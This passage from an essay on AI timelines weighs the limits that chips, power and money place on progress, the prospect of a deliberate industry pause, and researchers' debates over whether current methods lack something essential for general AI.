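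He also doubts that "able to run a company" describes a fixed level of skill. A successful company has an advantage over its competitors, and a model that every competitor can use gives none of them an advantage. Cotra agrees that the standard rises, since an AI running a business alone would compete with people who use AI. AI-run cafés may therefore take a long time to beat human-run ones, even if AI becomes much better at running cafés than today's managers are.

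Narayanan's speed limit mainly delays adoption, and he expects the effects on society to unfold over decades whatever happens inside AI companies. If he is right that learning requires deployment, slow adoption would also delay partly general AI itself. Cotra accepts that replacing every job would take a long time because cautious and heavily regulated professions would hold it up, but she is more concerned with where the first dramatic effects will appear.

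### Chips, power and money

Like 80,000 Hours, Patel expected in his 2025 essay that AI progress would slow after 2030 if AGI had not arrived by then. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought chips, electricity and the share of the economy available for training would limit further growth.

The supply of computing power is already showing some strain. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in mid-2026 than in December 2025. AI's computing power can grow quickly for now, partly because the industry is taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and games consoles. By 2030 it will already be using a huge share of them, so it will have much less left to take.

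Limits on inputs threaten demanding milestones more than modest ones. With fourfold annual growth, computing power doubles every six months. If growth fell to 50% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, computing power would double about every 20 months. If AI progress slowed in proportion, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double about every 14 months. Even if METR's 80% horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach one working month before 2030. At that rate it would reach one working year in October 2031, but a slowdown beginning in January 2031 would delay that to the second half of 2033.

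Automated researchers might compensate by finding better algorithms. *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane* argues that progress in some areas could make up for stagnation in others. It cites a conservative estimate by the research group Forethought that total research capability would grow about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. But this works only if one input can replace another. Tadepalli thinks a growing supply of chips for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, the faster pace also depends on chips.

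Wiblin also cites an AI researcher who said that some things that took him a year during his doctorate would now take an afternoon, thanks to shared code and better tools. These gains had kept the field moving at roughly the same speed, because the problems had become harder. The argument would be much weaker if AI kept improving as fast as before for a year or two after growth in computing power had clearly slowed.

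### A deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments could also decide to slow AI development. Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they want to be able to coordinate a pause if necessary. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools to manage its pace.

The researcher Paul Christiano calls for a pause in algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. He puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

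The delay caused by a pause in AI development would depend on what the pause covered. If companies stopped improving algorithms but kept building data centres, they would restart with far more computing power and might soon make up some of the lost time. A limit on training runs or chips would be harder to recover from. Neither kind of pause would stop employers from making better use of the models they already have, so adoption could continue while capability stopped improving.

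If the companies went on training stronger models at the same pace after promising restraint, forecasters would have reason to discount later promises.

### Whether something essential is missing

Some researchers think that today's methods will never produce general intelligence, however much computing power companies add. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows for as long as it operates. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton is pessimistic only about current models, since he considers the forgetting that O'Neill described "totally curable".

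Others suspect different gaps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do. Adam Marblestone, another guest on the podcast, thinks the key to the brain's abilities is its reward functions, not its architecture. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says the real question is whether AI is gaining the ability to originate ideas. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* considers memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight. It doesn't claim to know what is missing, only that something must be, because there is so much that AI still can't do.

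This disagreement weakens the case somewhat, because experts who can't agree on what is missing can hardly say how long it will take to find. Past candidates have also mattered less than people expected. For example, AI agents became useful in late 2025 even though, as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved continual learning.

A stronger version of the argument is that current AI may not be able to help find the missing piece. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but doesn't think it will make models "dramatically different in nature". O'Neill worries that going further may require a new invention that current AI can't help with. His example is GPT. DeepMind had been trying to reach general intelligence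 through games, and optimising that approach would never have led to what Alec Radford tried at OpenAI, which was predicting the next word in a huge amount of text.

Patel answers that such inventions often combine ideas that already exist. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has told him how someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Several researchers had already identified its main component, attention. AI is very good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields and doesn't get tired of trying them. No one knows whether it could also make a leap like Radford's.

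If current methods lack something essential, that would mainly delay fully general AI. An AI doesn't need to originate scientific ideas to keep accounts and write monthly reports. It may well need to learn on the job, though, and several of these researchers suspect that current methods can't produce that ability. The doubters' case would be weaker if AI devised a new way of learning that human researchers then adopted, or if current methods produced a model that picked up unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do.

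Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who is sceptical of very short timelines, expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by next year. Even so, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capability will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.
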